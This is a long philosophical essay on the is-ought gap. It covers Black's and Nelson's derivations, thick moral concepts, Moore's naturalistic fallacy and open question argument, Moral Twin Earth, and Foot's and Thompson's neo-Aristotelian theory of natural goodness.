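Black gave the name "Hume's Guillotine" to the principle that only factual statements follow from factual statements. *The Possibilities of Moral Advice* quotes him calling it "a dogma which ought by now to have been finally exploded". He classified statements by vocabulary. Descriptive ones contain "is" or "is not" and no words such as "should", "must" or "may". By that standard, he had derived a "should" from two descriptive statements. He thought that anyone who accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion was probably joking or speaking a different language.

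Jedynak also describes a 1965 reply by M. F. Cohen, who held that "should" statements encourage or permit actions and are neither true nor false, so they cannot follow from true premises. This view rules out too much, because "Every player should shake hands, and Fischer is a player, so Fischer should shake hands" is a good argument, and Cohen would have to reject it or explain validity in some other way.

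It is more useful to change the aim in Black's argument. Suppose a poisoner wants to kill his aunt and can do so only by putting arsenic in her tea. If "should" means only that his aim requires it, then he should use the arsenic, but this adds hardly anything to the premises. If "should" means that he morally ought to, or even that he has a good reason to, the conclusion follows only with a further premise that people ought to do whatever their aims require. Hardly anyone would accept that premise after considering the poisoner. Fischer's case seems different because nobody objects to a checkmate.

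Black could reply that advice relative to an aim is still advice, and that he never claimed it was moral. He also noticed that someone might accept both premises and still decline to advise Fischer, without being irrational. He inferred a gap between theory and practice that only the person deciding can cross. This concession weakens his case considerably, since an adviser may hold back because he does not endorse Fischer's aim, and endorsing it is a normative step.

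*On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* makes the related objection that Black misunderstood Hume's thesis. Most people take the thesis to concern ethical conclusions, but Black took it to cover every non-factual conclusion. So even if advice about moving a queen is not a statement of fact, deriving it from facts does not show that facts entail anything ethical.

Arguments like Black's are common in public debate. Someone might say that the city wants to prevent 400 deaths a year, that a vaccine mandate is the only way to do it, and that the city should therefore adopt the mandate. A resident who objects to compulsion can accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

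### Aunt Dahlia's belief

The philosopher Mark Nelson published a neater argument in 1995, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody can object that it is only about the rules of a game or the means to an end. The case for calling both premises descriptive is that one is about what a woman believes and the other is about how accurate her beliefs are.

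The first premise contains the word "ought" but isn't normative, because it only reports a belief about what ought to be done. Bertie, who dreads marrying Madeline, can agree that his aunt believes this and add that she is wrong. As Pigden notes, "X believes that P" does not imply P. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected and rated criticisms of Nelson's argument and other positions. Three of the researchers gave the criticism that the first premise "already contains an 'ought'" overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, although an AI model judged it convincing. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to the criticism that the second premise is normative.

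The second premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, covers her moral beliefs too. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that if she believes someone ought to do something, then that person ought to do it. That makes it a bridging premise, even though it contains no moral word. Singer's test gives the same result. If we keep Dahlia's mind the same but change the norms so that Bertie may stay single, she still believes that he ought to marry Madeline. That belief is now false, so the second premise is false too.

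A defender can reply that the second premise has moral consequences only because of what Dahlia happens to believe. If all her beliefs were about cookery, it would have none, and it seems odd for a sentence to become normative because someone has formed an opinion. But on Singer's test the sentence is normative whatever Dahlia actually believes, because in many possible worlds she has moral beliefs whose truth depends on the norms.

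Another defence is that someone could have good evidence for the second premise without knowing anything about Bertie's duties, because Dahlia might have been right about everything that anybody has been able to check. But if she has only been checked on racehorses and her cook's habits, that is weak evidence about her moral judgement. To check that, we would need some moral knowledge of our own. The same problem arises with real authorities. "The ethics committee thinks the hospital ought to stop the trial, and the committee is always right" relies on the committee's moral judgement, even though its record may sound factual.

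### Rude, cruel and lewd

Some words seem to describe and evaluate at the same time. "Wrong" tells us very little about what somebody did, while "cruel" tells us much more. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts of this second kind "thick", and his examples included courage, brutality and promise. Philippa Foot had already used one against the is-ought gap in her 1958 article *Moral Arguments*. Her example was rudeness, and we can set it out as follows:

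1. A guest's behaviour caused offence by showing a lack of respect.
2. So it was rude.
3. So it was, to that extent, bad.

Foot held that anyone who grants that the guest gave offence in this way must also grant that he was rude, unless she gives up the concept of rudeness. Yet people use "rude" to express disapproval. If Foot is right, the facts can establish an evaluation, and someone who accepts those facts is not free to decide for herself whether it applies.

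Hare replied by separating a word's evaluative meaning from the criteria for applying it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* uses knives as an example. Calling a knife good commends it because of what "good" means, but the speaker has decided to adopt the principle that sharp knives are good. On this view, someone who despises etiquette can accept all the facts about the guest and decline to condemn him. Foot denied that people can simply decide which facts count in this way.

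Williams and Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone could carry out Hare's separation. Williams argued that the world guides our use of thick concepts, which also give us reasons to act, and that an outsider cannot follow a community's use of such a concept without some grasp of its evaluative point. A neutral substitute for "cruel", such as "intentionally inflicting suffering", covers a good deal of ordinary punishment and leaves out some cruel neglect. Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), pointed out that a parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel has already criticised him and need not add that he is a bad teacher. A historian can also use the word to explain events, as in the claim that a regime's cruelties provoked a rebellion. Putnam concluded that fact and value are "entangled" in such words.

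Entanglement is a good reason to doubt that every premise is either purely descriptive or purely normative, but it does not show that descriptive premises entail normative conclusions. If "the regime was cruel" is partly evaluative, an argument that begins with it already has a normative premise. Entanglement may even make Foot's argument harder to defend. If no neutral description matches "cruel", we have less reason to expect a neutral description to guarantee that an act is cruel, although some, such as burning a cat for fun, might.

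Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), denies that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. He thinks speakers convey it by using the word, much as they convey other things they take for granted in conversation. People who see nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality will not call a show lewd. They are also reluctant to say that it is not lewd, or to ask whether it is, because those sentences too suggest that such displays are bad. If the condemnation were simply part of what speakers assert with "lewd", denying that the show was lewd should cancel it.

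Väyrynen's opponents can reply that the condemnation is a presupposition, a part of the word's meaning that remains when the sentence is denied. Both "she has stopped smoking" and "she has not stopped smoking" suggest that she used to smoke. They can add that "it was cruel, but in no way bad" sounds close to a contradiction. Väyrynen thinks that general facts about conversation explain such evidence more simply. If he is right, the step from "rude" to "bad" needs a further premise that rude behaviour is bad, which a critic can reject. If Williams and Putnam are right, "rude" already contains the evaluation, but a critic can still dispute the step from the offence to the rudeness.

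### Looking for moral words

These cases show that the presence check cannot work by searching for moral words. Suppose someone argues that the city ought to adopt the mandate because the health board believes it ought to, and the board is never wrong. A search for moral words would flag the premise about the board's belief, which asserts no duty, and miss the premise that the board is never wrong, which supplies the norm. Singer's test classifies both premises correctly.

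Thick words are harder to check, because their normative force may depend on the speaker. The resident may call the mandate "coercive" as a complaint, while a supporter may accept the word because the city would fine people who refuse, and see nothing wrong with that. If the resident argues that the city ought not to adopt the mandate because it is coercive, her argument passes only if the checker counts "coercive" as normative. She can remove this dependence by adding the premise that a city ought not to coerce people into medical treatment, which is the claim the supporter wants to dispute.

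The argument "The mayor promised a referendum, so he ought to hold one" has no explicit normative premise. Searle would say it needs none, and in most conversations nobody would ask for one. But if the mayor made the promise to win votes and now thinks a referendum would be harmful, the dispute may be over whether he ought to keep it.

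## Moore's naturalistic fallacy and the open question argument

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good", and he called the attempt the naturalistic fallacy. If similar reasoning applies to "ought", nobody can use a definition to get from facts to duties, which the health official tried to do when she defined the city's duty in terms of deaths prevented. Many people now use Moore's phrase for inferring an "ought" from an "is", or for praising whatever is natural, but someone can make any one of these three mistakes without making the other two.

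### What Moore charged

Moore says in his first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, that to define a thing is to state the parts that always make it up. We can define a horse this way because it is complex, but we can't define yellow, which is simple. A physicist can tell us which light vibrations make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and nobody would have discovered them without first noticing that colours differ. Moore thinks good is simple in the same way. He accepts that all good things may share some other property, just as all yellow things produce a certain vibration, and he agrees that ethics should look for such properties. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that any of them is what goodness is.

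Moore did not deny that pleasure is good, but he thought that saying so is informative only if goodness is different from pleasure. We can call pleasure good without thinking that "pleasure" and "good" mean the same thing, just as we can call an orange yellow without thinking that "orange" means "yellow".

Moore also thought that these definitions left philosophers with nothing to argue about. Suppose one philosopher defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired". The second tries to refute the first by showing that people desire many things besides pleasure. Even if he succeeds, he has only proved something about psychology, and the first philosopher can keep her definition. They may instead be disagreeing about how most people use the word, but the way people use a word gives nobody a reason to act.

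Moore's main example in his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, is the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer argued that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved than warlike conduct, then claimed that it had gained "ethical sanction". Moore objected that Spencer had not shown that more evolved conduct is better. Darwin's theory does not show this either, because "the fittest" in his sense are only the fittest to survive. If the earth cooled, a species we consider far lower than ourselves might outlast us.

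Moore conceded that Spencer was inconsistent, since elsewhere Spencer held that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. Moore also allowed that more evolved conduct might be better. Saying so is not a fallacy, but to support the claim we would first have to work out what is better, and then we would hardly need the theory of evolution.

The word "naturalistic" is misleading, because Moore also found the fallacy in definitions that refer to a reality beyond nature. In a later chapter, *Metaphysical Ethics*, he accuses the Stoics, Spinoza and Kant of supposing that facts about such a reality can show what is good. One such theory holds that the ideal life realises a person's "true self". Moore replies that if it would be good to become a certain kind of self, it would be just as good if that self were imaginary. Similar reasoning counts against defining "good" as "commanded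 by God".

It is hard to say exactly what the fallacy is. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds at least three versions in Moore's *Principia Ethica*: that good is definable, that it is identical with some other property, and that it is identical with some natural or metaphysical property. The difference matters for hedonism. Moore thought that pleasure was simple too, so a hedonist who says that goodness is pleasure has not divided goodness into parts, as a definition in Moore's sense would, yet she is plainly one of his targets. In an unfinished preface, Moore called his original discussion "a mass of confusions" and said that the third version came closer than the first to what he wanted to reject.

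### The open question argument

Moore's argument for all this has two stages. Using "pleasant" as the proposed definition, and following Sinclair's reconstruction fairly closely, we can set it out like this:

1. If "good" means "pleasant", then nobody who understands the words can seriously ask whether what is pleasant is good.
2. People who understand the words do seriously ask this.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
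4. The same is true of every other natural or metaphysical definition.
5. So "good" has no natural or metaphysical definition.
6. If so, "good" either names something simple and indefinable or means nothing.
7. "Good" means something.
8. So "good" names something simple and indefinable.

The teenagers who torture a cat for fun illustrate the second step. It would be silly to ask whether their pleasure is pleasant, but even someone who thinks that all pleasure is good can understand the question of whether it is good. Moore also tested a more complicated definition, on which "good" means "what we desire to desire". The question "Is it good to desire to desire A?" makes sense, but on this definition it would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore was sure that nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind.

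The fourth step generalises from examples, so an untried definition might succeed. The sixth step leaves out the possibility that "good" has a meaning without naming any property. Non-cognitivists took this option and kept the first stage of the argument. They explained that the question stays open because calling something good commits the speaker to favouring it, while describing it does not.

Moore's definition of "ought" failed the open question test. In *Principia Ethica* he held that "one ought to do X" means "X will produce the most good possible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell soon persuaded him that the definition was wrong. When we say that people ought to do what will produce the most good, we do not just mean that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. The health official has the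 same difficulty, since the resident can agree that a mandate would prevent the most deaths and still ask whether the city ought to adopt it.

### Whether the question is really open

William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore had begged the question. A hedonist who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will reject the second step. She will say that people who wonder whether pleasure is good have not fully grasped what they are asking, and Moore cannot assume that they have. Moore's defenders reply that "pleasure is good" looks like a claim someone could dispute, unlike "pleasure is pleasure" or even "a bachelor is an unmarried man". This is a fair reply, because how a sentence strikes competent speakers is some evidence about its meaning, whichever theory they hold.

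Such evidence can mislead, however, because some correct analyses tell us something new. A child may use the word "circle" for years before learning that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at a fixed distance from a centre. "Good" might also have a correct analysis that we have not recognised. Philosophers use the term "paradox of analysis" for the puzzle of how a correct analysis can be informative if it only repeats what a concept already contains.

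Moore's defenders answer that we eventually stop doubting a correct analysis. Once the child understands the definition of a circle, she can't seriously wonder whether some circle fails to fit it. But a hedonist who has thought about pleasure all her life can still see what her opponents are disputing. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, adds that philosophers have found very few convincing and informative analyses of the concepts that matter to them. These replies make the argument strong evidence, though not proof, against any short definition of "good". Sinclair notes that even some of its defenders claim only a presumption in its favour, because our sense that moral words have a special meaning might be an illusion.

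Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thought that the argument only exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists, without disproving naturalism. Moore himself gives the example of philosophers who define "good" as having a certain property and then announce, as an important discovery, that whatever has that property is good. By their own definition, they have discovered only that whatever has the property has it. A hedonist can avoid the inconsistency by accepting that "pleasure is good" is trivial, but then she can't offer it as a further reason to pursue pleasure.

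Frank Jackson, partly in work with Philip Pettit, proposed an analysis that would explain why Moore's questions seem open. He starts from ordinary moral thinking as a whole, including which acts people regard as clearly wrong, how they connect words such as "wrong" and "permissible", and how their moral judgements motivate them. On this theory, which he and Pettit call moral functionalism, "wrong" refers to whatever property best fits the word's role in ordinary moral thinking.

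*Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow, 2024) compares Jackson's network of moral principles to grammar, because people can follow the principles without being able to state them. Some of the principles may be mistaken, and Jackson relies on an improved future version, which he calls "mature folk morality". If Jackson is right, someone could fully understand "wrong" and still not recognise which natural property it picks out. This answers Moore better than any one-line definition, but an analysis that nobody can write out in full is difficult to test.

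### Water, H2O and Moral Twin Earth

Goodness might be a natural property even if nobody can define the word. Before modern chemistry, people knew what "water" meant and could sensibly wonder what water was made of. It was H2O, but "water" and "H2O" do not mean the same thing, and chemists had to discover the identity by experiment. Moore overlooked this possibility because, as Sinclair explains, he thought the meaning of a word was the thing it referred to. He therefore thought that showing two words differed in meaning also showed that they named different properties.

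Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, known as the Cornell realists, used this comparison to defend naturalism. Boyd's account of reference explains how a word could pick out a property that its users cannot define. As Horgan and Timmons (1996) summarise it in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. People learn to recognise clear cases, pass on roughly true beliefs and defer to experts, so that over time what they say with the word becomes approximately true of that property. For ethics, Brink suggested that an act or policy might be good to the extent that it helps people survive and flourish, by meeting their needs and wants and supporting their distinctively human capacities.

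Derek Parfit replied that the idea of water contains a gap that the idea of goodness lacks. Water is whatever stuff explains how the liquid in lakes and rivers behaves, and chemists filled the gap with H2O. Some defenders of Moore accept the lesson about water and limit their claims. *Semantic Naturalism and the New Naturalistic Fallacy*, for instance, offers a revised version of Moore's argument that applies only to theories that reduce moral expressions to non-moral ones.

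Horgan and Timmons attacked the comparison by adapting Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "my glass is full of water" and her twin says "no, it isn't", they are probably not disagreeing, because her word refers to H2O and her twin's refers to XYZ.

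Moral Twin Earth differs from Earth in which property regulates the use of the word "good". On Earth, it is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is maximising happiness within absolute limits, such as a ban on breaking promises. People in both places use the word to criticise each other and to decide what to do. Suppose that someone maximises happiness by breaking a promise. A visitor from Earth calls the act good, and her twin denies it. On Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties and could both be right, but most people would say that they really disagree. So "good" does not seem to work like "water". In effect, Horgan and Timmons raise Moore's question again, because someone can know that an act has the property that regulates our use of "good" and still ask whether the act is good.

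They later used the same argument against Jackson. If the two planets have slightly different moral networks, his theory also implies that their inhabitants mean different things by "wrong". David Merli replied that we should imagine the case in more detail. If both planets have finished their moral inquiries, and each has what it regards as decisive answers to the other's arguments, we might doubt that they are discussing the same subject. McPherson objects that if inquiry ended only because of effective propaganda, the two sides could still be disagreeing about the same thing. If it ended because each side had inquired well, they will presumably disagree about what counts as inquiring well.

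Elliott and Isserow give the more promising reply that people can disagree while meaning different things by their words, because disagreement depends on their attitudes. The visitor and her twin could disagree about whether to keep promises even if each has said something true. This protects naturalism from the objection, but it also means that the truth of a moral sentence may not settle a practical dispute. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) illustrates this with a traveller who knows all the moral facts in both planets' senses but would still have to decide which set of facts to act on.

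### Three errors with one name

Philosophers are partly responsible for the confusion over Moore's phrase. Sinclair reports that by the 1960s many of them, including MacIntyre and Searle, took the naturalistic fallacy to be the inference from "is" to "ought". *Principia Ethica* never mentions Hume, and most of it is about "good". But Moore did write that inferring "This is good in itself" from claims about the nature of reality commits the fallacy. Someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" is likely to infer that whatever is pleasant is good, so the two errors often occur together. They are still different errors, and an argument can contain Moore's alone:

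> "Good" means "commanded by God". God commands fasting. So fasting is good.

If Moore is right, the definition is false. But the speaker has stated the connection between the command and the value, so she has not skipped a step. She also does not praise anything for being natural.

The vaccine argument, which goes straight from the 400 deaths prevented to what the city ought to do, contains at most the is-ought error. The speaker does not define "ought", and may agree with Moore that nobody can, nor does he say that mandates are natural. He makes the is-ought error only if he thinks the figure proves his conclusion by itself. If he is relying on an unstated moral premise, his argument is incomplete, but he has made no logical mistake.

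An appeal to nature can be valid and include an explicit evaluative premise:

> Whatever is natural is good. Dying of old age is natural. So dying of old age is good.

The speaker's mistake is to believe the first premise, that everything natural is good, since smallpox is natural too. She need not think that "natural" and "good" mean the same thing. Moore discussed a less crude version, on which "natural" means "normal" or "healthy". He pointed out that Shakespeare's genius was not normal. He also noted that "healthy" can mislead us because it sometimes means "normal" and sometimes already implies "good". Public arguments about medicine and technology often appeal to nature in one of these ways. Philippa Foot's later theory, which judges human beings as members of their kind, does not depend on the first premise.

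Checking for a missing premise would therefore catch only the vaccine argument. The appeal to nature passes both the presence check and the completeness check, as does the argument about fasting if we count its definition as normative. Both of these speakers have stated the premise that their opponents should attack.

### Whether an identity is a normative premise

If a naturalist theory of goodness is true, someone can argue from natural facts to a value by stating the theory. A follower of Brink might say:

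> For a policy to be good is for it to help people survive and flourish. The vaccine mandate would do that. So the vaccine mandate is good.

The premises entail the conclusion, but without the first premise, the rest would not, even if the first is necessarily true. For the same reason, "The glass contains water, so it contains oxygen" needs a premise about chemistry.

A naturalist could deny that the first premise is normative, because in her view it only identifies a certain property, just as "water is H2O" does, and doesn't prescribe any action. If she is right, she has reached a value from purely descriptive premises. Singer's test is whether changing the norms could make the premise false. It cannot settle the matter, because she will say that no possible norms could, while her opponent will say that some could. Pigden's substitution test does better, since it does not depend on which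 norms are possible. If we replace "good" with "expensive" in the conclusion but not in the premises, the argument is no longer valid. Its validity therefore depends on the word "good" in the first premise, so that premise counts as moral in this argument.

The way naturalists support such identities is another reason to count the identities as normative. Brink thinks we find out what goodness is by asking which moral theory best fits all our beliefs, including our moral ones, whereas chemists needed no moral beliefs to discover that water is H2O. The resident who objects to compulsory treatment could agree that the mandate would help people survive and flourish but still reject the identity because it leaves out consent. This would be a moral objection, and the naturalist would have to answer it with moral reasons.

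Counting the identity as normative does not refute naturalism, because the identity may still be true. The speaker only has to state it as a premise, whether he regards it as a definition, a discovery or a moral principle. Jackson's theory makes this harder because nobody can state the whole network as a premise. Someone who accepts the theory would have to pick out the part that applies to the case, perhaps that a city may compel treatment when enough lives depend on it. The resident could dispute that as she would any other moral claim.

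## Natural goodness: judging humans as members of a kind

Anyone who knows what knives are for can tell that a blunt one is a bad knife, without appealing to a moral principle. Neo-Aristotelian philosophers, who revive Aristotle's idea that the virtues make someone a good human being, think that moral judgements of people work in a similar way. They argue that facts about a person and about human life can together show that the person is acting badly. If they are right, some moral arguments do not need the normative premise that critics say is missing.

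### Good knives and needy plants

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) argued that "good" behaves like "big" rather than "red". A red book is a book and is red. "Big flea" can't be split in this way, because a flea is an animal, and a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach also gave the example of a person who sees that a distant object is red while his colour-blind friend, who has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car. Together they can work out that it is a red car, but they could not discover in the same way that it is a good car. Geach concluded that nothing is simply good, only a good car, a good knife or a good something else. He therefore rejected the use of "good" in "pleasure is good", the kind of sentence that interested Moore.

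Geach also held that "good" describes things. Someone bored by cricket can still explain what makes a wicket good for batting, and a man who calls somebody a good burglar is not recommending him. His opponents, the moral philosophers then at Oxford, objected that a good knife and a good stomach have nothing in common for the word to describe. Geach answered that there is no single number we can multiply every number by to get its square, yet each number has a definite square. Similarly, once we know what an A is, we can work out what a good A is, whatever our tastes. He admitted that getting from "human being" to "good human being" was much harder, but he thought it could be done.

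Human beings are a harder case than knives because people make knives for a purpose, and it is not obvious that humans have one. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, turned to living things, which can do well or badly even though nobody designed them for a purpose. Saying that a plant needs a certain environment means that it will not flourish without it. Anscombe thought this step from "is" to "needs" was "not in the least dubious". A gardener who wants the plant dead will not act on the need, but the plant still has it. In her view, Hume's reasoning confuses the truth of such a claim with its influence on what people do.

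Anscombe agreed with Hume that nobody can infer "morally ought" from "is". She thought this special "ought" came from belief in a divine lawgiver. When people gave up that belief, the word kept its force but lost its meaning, as the word "criminal" might if a society abolished and forgot its criminal courts. She recommended dropping the moral "ought" and asking whether an act is unjust, and whether human beings need justice in order to flourish. She suggested that perhaps the human species "has" certain virtues just as it has a certain number of teeth, which is not the average number in people's mouths. But she saw a "huge gap" in this programme, because philosophers had no satisfactory account of human flourishing. She found it hard to accept that a virtuous man who was hungry, friendless and in pain was flourishing.

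### What the wolf does

Michael Thompson developed the remark about teeth in *The Representation of Life* (1995). He examines the kind of sentence found in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "The wolf hunts in packs" or "The bobcat breeds in spring". He calls these natural-historical judgements and argues that they do not reduce to any more familiar kind of generalisation.

A field guide's statements about a species are not universal claims, because a wolf that hunts alone does not refute the statement that wolves hunt in packs. Nor are they claims about most members of the species. It is true that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, even though most mayflies die before breeding. Thompson also imagines a jellyfish that lays hundreds of eggs. A naturalist will describe how the egg grows into an adult, although hardly any eggs do, since otherwise the sea would soon fill with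 jellyfish.

We cannot tell what counts as interference until we know how a species lives, so we already need that knowledge to read these sentences as describing what happens if nothing interferes. Bobcat cubs die if their mother leaves them alone and grow if she nurses them. Nobody regards her nursing as interference, because we already know that bobcats nurse their young. A caterpillar, by contrast, starts life without its mother's care.

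Thompson supports his case by pointing out that true statements about a species can be combined. If "the wolf hunts in packs" and "the wolf has four legs" are both true, then so is "the wolf hunts in packs and has four legs". Statements about most members of a group cannot always be combined this way, because most people in a town may own a car and most may own a dog although fewer than half own both. Thompson adds that combining enough true statements about a species can produce a description that no member has ever satisfied.

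Thompson then offers a rule for getting from such judgements to evaluations. From "The S is F" and "This S is not F", we may infer that this S is defective in not being F. One could also make up a rule for calling something odd when it differs from most things of its type, but being unusual does not count against it. Thompson thinks that an organism's kind, or "life form", matters much more deeply, because we cannot describe the organism without referring to its kind. For example, an amoeba reproduces when it divides, but a human being does not reproduce when one of their cells divides in much the same way. We need to know what kind of organism we are looking at to tell which process is taking place, and Thompson argues that we need no further information to see that something has gone wrong with the organism.

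### From the wolf to the promise-breaker

Philippa Foot applied Thompson's ideas to ethics in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She had long opposed the view that facts support a moral judgement only once a person has decided to place a value on them. According to Voorhoeve (2009), in *Conversations on Ethics*, her early articles argued that only matters of human good and harm could count as moral considerations. Her later book explains where the standard comes from, and we can set out its pattern with a wolf that eats without hunting:

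1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. They feed themselves and their young by doing so.
3. This wolf eats its share but does not join the hunt.
4. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

In the second step, Foot adds to Thompson's rule by counting only traits that play a part in the animal's life. Without this addition, a wolf with an unusual patch of fur would be defective. Levy (2009) points out that whether an animal is defective depends on the trait's general role, so a slow deer is defective even if a hunter's trap happens to catch a fast one. The defect also need not harm the animal that has it. A honeybee that does not dance may be comfortable while the rest of the hive goes without the information its dance would have given.

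Jones, who promised Smith five dollars in Searle's example, can take the wolf's place:

1. Human beings make promises and keep them.
2. Much of what is good in human life depends on this, because people have to rely on others whom they can neither force nor watch.
3. Jones breaks his promises whenever it suits him.
4. So Jones is defective in that respect.

Foot locates the defect in Jones's will. She borrows Anscombe's term "Aristotelian necessity" for something people need in order to have some good, such as keeping promises. Searle's derivation worked equally well for duelling, a problem he could not solve. Foot can use Anscombe's idea to explain why keeping promises matters while denying that accepting challenges does, because human beings live perfectly well without duels.

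However, the two arguments differ in their second step. A wolf's good consists in maintaining itself and reproducing, but Foot does not think this is true of human beings. She denies, for example, that choosing to have no children is a defect. The argument about Jones therefore relies on a conception of what is good in a human life, which a study of survival and reproduction could not supply.

Rosalind Hursthouse gives a fuller list of standards in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Settegast, in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, calls it one of the first systematic treatments of modern virtue ethics. Hursthouse judges social animals by how well they are equipped for four ends:

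- the survival of the individual
- the continuance of the species
- the pleasures, and the freedom from pain, characteristic of their kind
- the good functioning of the social group

The free-riding wolf may serve the first three ends and fail only the fourth. Hursthouse argues that human virtues such as honesty and courage serve these ends too, but she thinks reason makes a large difference. People, unlike wolves, can and do consider whether some other way of life would be better. She therefore says that the characteristic human way of living is to do what we can rightly see we have reason to do. Lying would not be characteristic of human beings in this sense even if a survey showed that most people lie. But "rightly" is a normative word, so in her version of the theory the description of human life already contains a norm.

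### Functions and fitness

The biological account of what traits are for may not support Foot's view. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that such functions ultimately serve the copying of genes, which need not benefit the animal or its species. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs his rival fathered, which makes their mothers ready to mate with him sooner. "The male lion kills his rival's cubs" could be a line in a nature documentary, so by Foot's pattern a lion that spared them would be defective.

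That is an odd thing to say about a lion, and the same reasoning is alarming when applied to humans. If hostility to strangers helped our ancestors leave descendants, someone who welcomes strangers might be a defective human being. Joseph Millum argued in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006) that Foot's judgements about living things require an evolutionary account of function, and that evolution is unlikely to have made people as virtuous as they could be. Jay Odenbaugh added in 2017 that functions produced by cultural evolution would lead to equally implausible moral judgements. He thinks neo-Aristotelians must either revise morality in troubling ways or adopt a kind of vitalism, the view that living things involve something beyond what science recognises.

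Even the free-riding wolf is a doubtful case. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”* reports John Hare's objection that whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it should be in a species. A large pack might easily support a few idlers, and idling might persist because it benefits them.

Thompson replies that natural-historical judgements are not hypotheses about the past. When students dissecting a live frog ask why its heart is beating, "to circulate the blood" is a good answer, and people could give it long before anyone had thought of natural selection. Micah Lott's *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012) defends this position against FitzPatrick, arguing that an evolutionary account of living things neither discredits nor replaces judgements about life forms.

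This reply seems right about how people ordinarily talk about hearts and roots. But a wolf can still be evaluated either by how well it lives the life of its species or by how well it spreads its genes, and both standards may be legitimate. A neo-Aristotelian then has to explain why the first standard, rather than the second, bears on ethics. It isn't enough to answer that the first is natural, because the second is natural too.

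John Hacker-Wright's reply in *What Is Natural about Foot's Ethical Naturalism?* (2009) deals with the human case more directly. He argues that Foot takes her conception of human beings from how they understand themselves, and not from biology at all. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), Thompson explains how this might be possible. Someone who gets up from the kitchen table to take a camera upstairs knows what he is doing without watching himself do it, while another person in the kitchen can know this only by observing him. Thompson suggests that people may also know what good human reasoning is by engaging in it, although an investigator from Mars would have to study us from outside.

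If so, discoveries about our ancestors cannot undermine Foot's view, but the comparison with wolves supports it less than it first appeared to. A naturalist learns how wolves live by watching them. Thompson admits that we can judge which ways of thinking are characteristic of humans only by relying on our own judgements about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. Those judgements come from our upbringing and reflection.

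Scott Woodcock turned this difficulty into a dilemma for Foot. Either her natural norms have morally objectionable results, or she avoids those results by relying on a standard that does not come from natural norms. Jordan accepts that her standard does not rest on what is empirically typical of human beings. But he considers this a problem only if she is trying to prove a particular conception of human goodness, and he thinks she is not. That is a reasonable defence of Foot's theory of what moral judgements are, but it also means that the theory alone is not enough to convince Jones that he should keep his promises.

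In 2020 Tim Lewens objected that it is unclear what makes one natural-historical judgement true and a competing one false. He also argued that even if we have to think of organisms as members of life forms, it does not follow that life forms exist, since we may be projecting them onto nature. Defenders of life forms reply with what they call a transcendental argument, which draws on Thompson's point that we cannot recognise something as alive without implicitly appealing to its life form. This does not help much with Lewens's first objection. Ecologists can settle most disputes about wolves by observing packs further, but more observation will not settle which human traits belong to a good life.

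### Are the premises descriptive?

In the wolf's case, Thompson thinks they are. He rejects the suggestion that "The horse has four legs" secretly means that every horse ought to have four legs, because field guides and biochemistry textbooks plainly state facts. When we call a three-legged horse defective, we add only facts about horses in general to the facts about that horse. Thompson lists the complaint that such a theory derives "ought" from "is" among the objections that are "notoriously difficult to understand".

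The logical gap is still there. If we replace "defective" with "purple" in the conclusion about the wolf, the argument keeps its form but becomes absurd. The original argument is formally valid only if we add Thompson's rule as a premise. Anscombe did not claim that her own examples were formally valid. She thought it obvious that a customer owes the grocer money if he ordered potatoes, the grocer delivered them and a bill arrived, but such facts do not always entail a debt, she added, because special circumstances can change what they amount to.

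Thompson can reply that his rule only explains what "natural defect" means. For wolves this is hard to dispute, partly because accepting it commits us to so little. A sheep farmer can agree that a wolf with no interest in hunting is defective as a wolf and still prefer such wolves. A critic might therefore compare "defective as a wolf" to "illegal according to the rules of chess", which describes how something measures up to a standard without recommending that standard. The comparison is imperfect, because people invented the rules of chess while Thompson holds that the wolf's standard belongs to the wolf, but that difference gives the farmer no reason to care about the wolf's standard.

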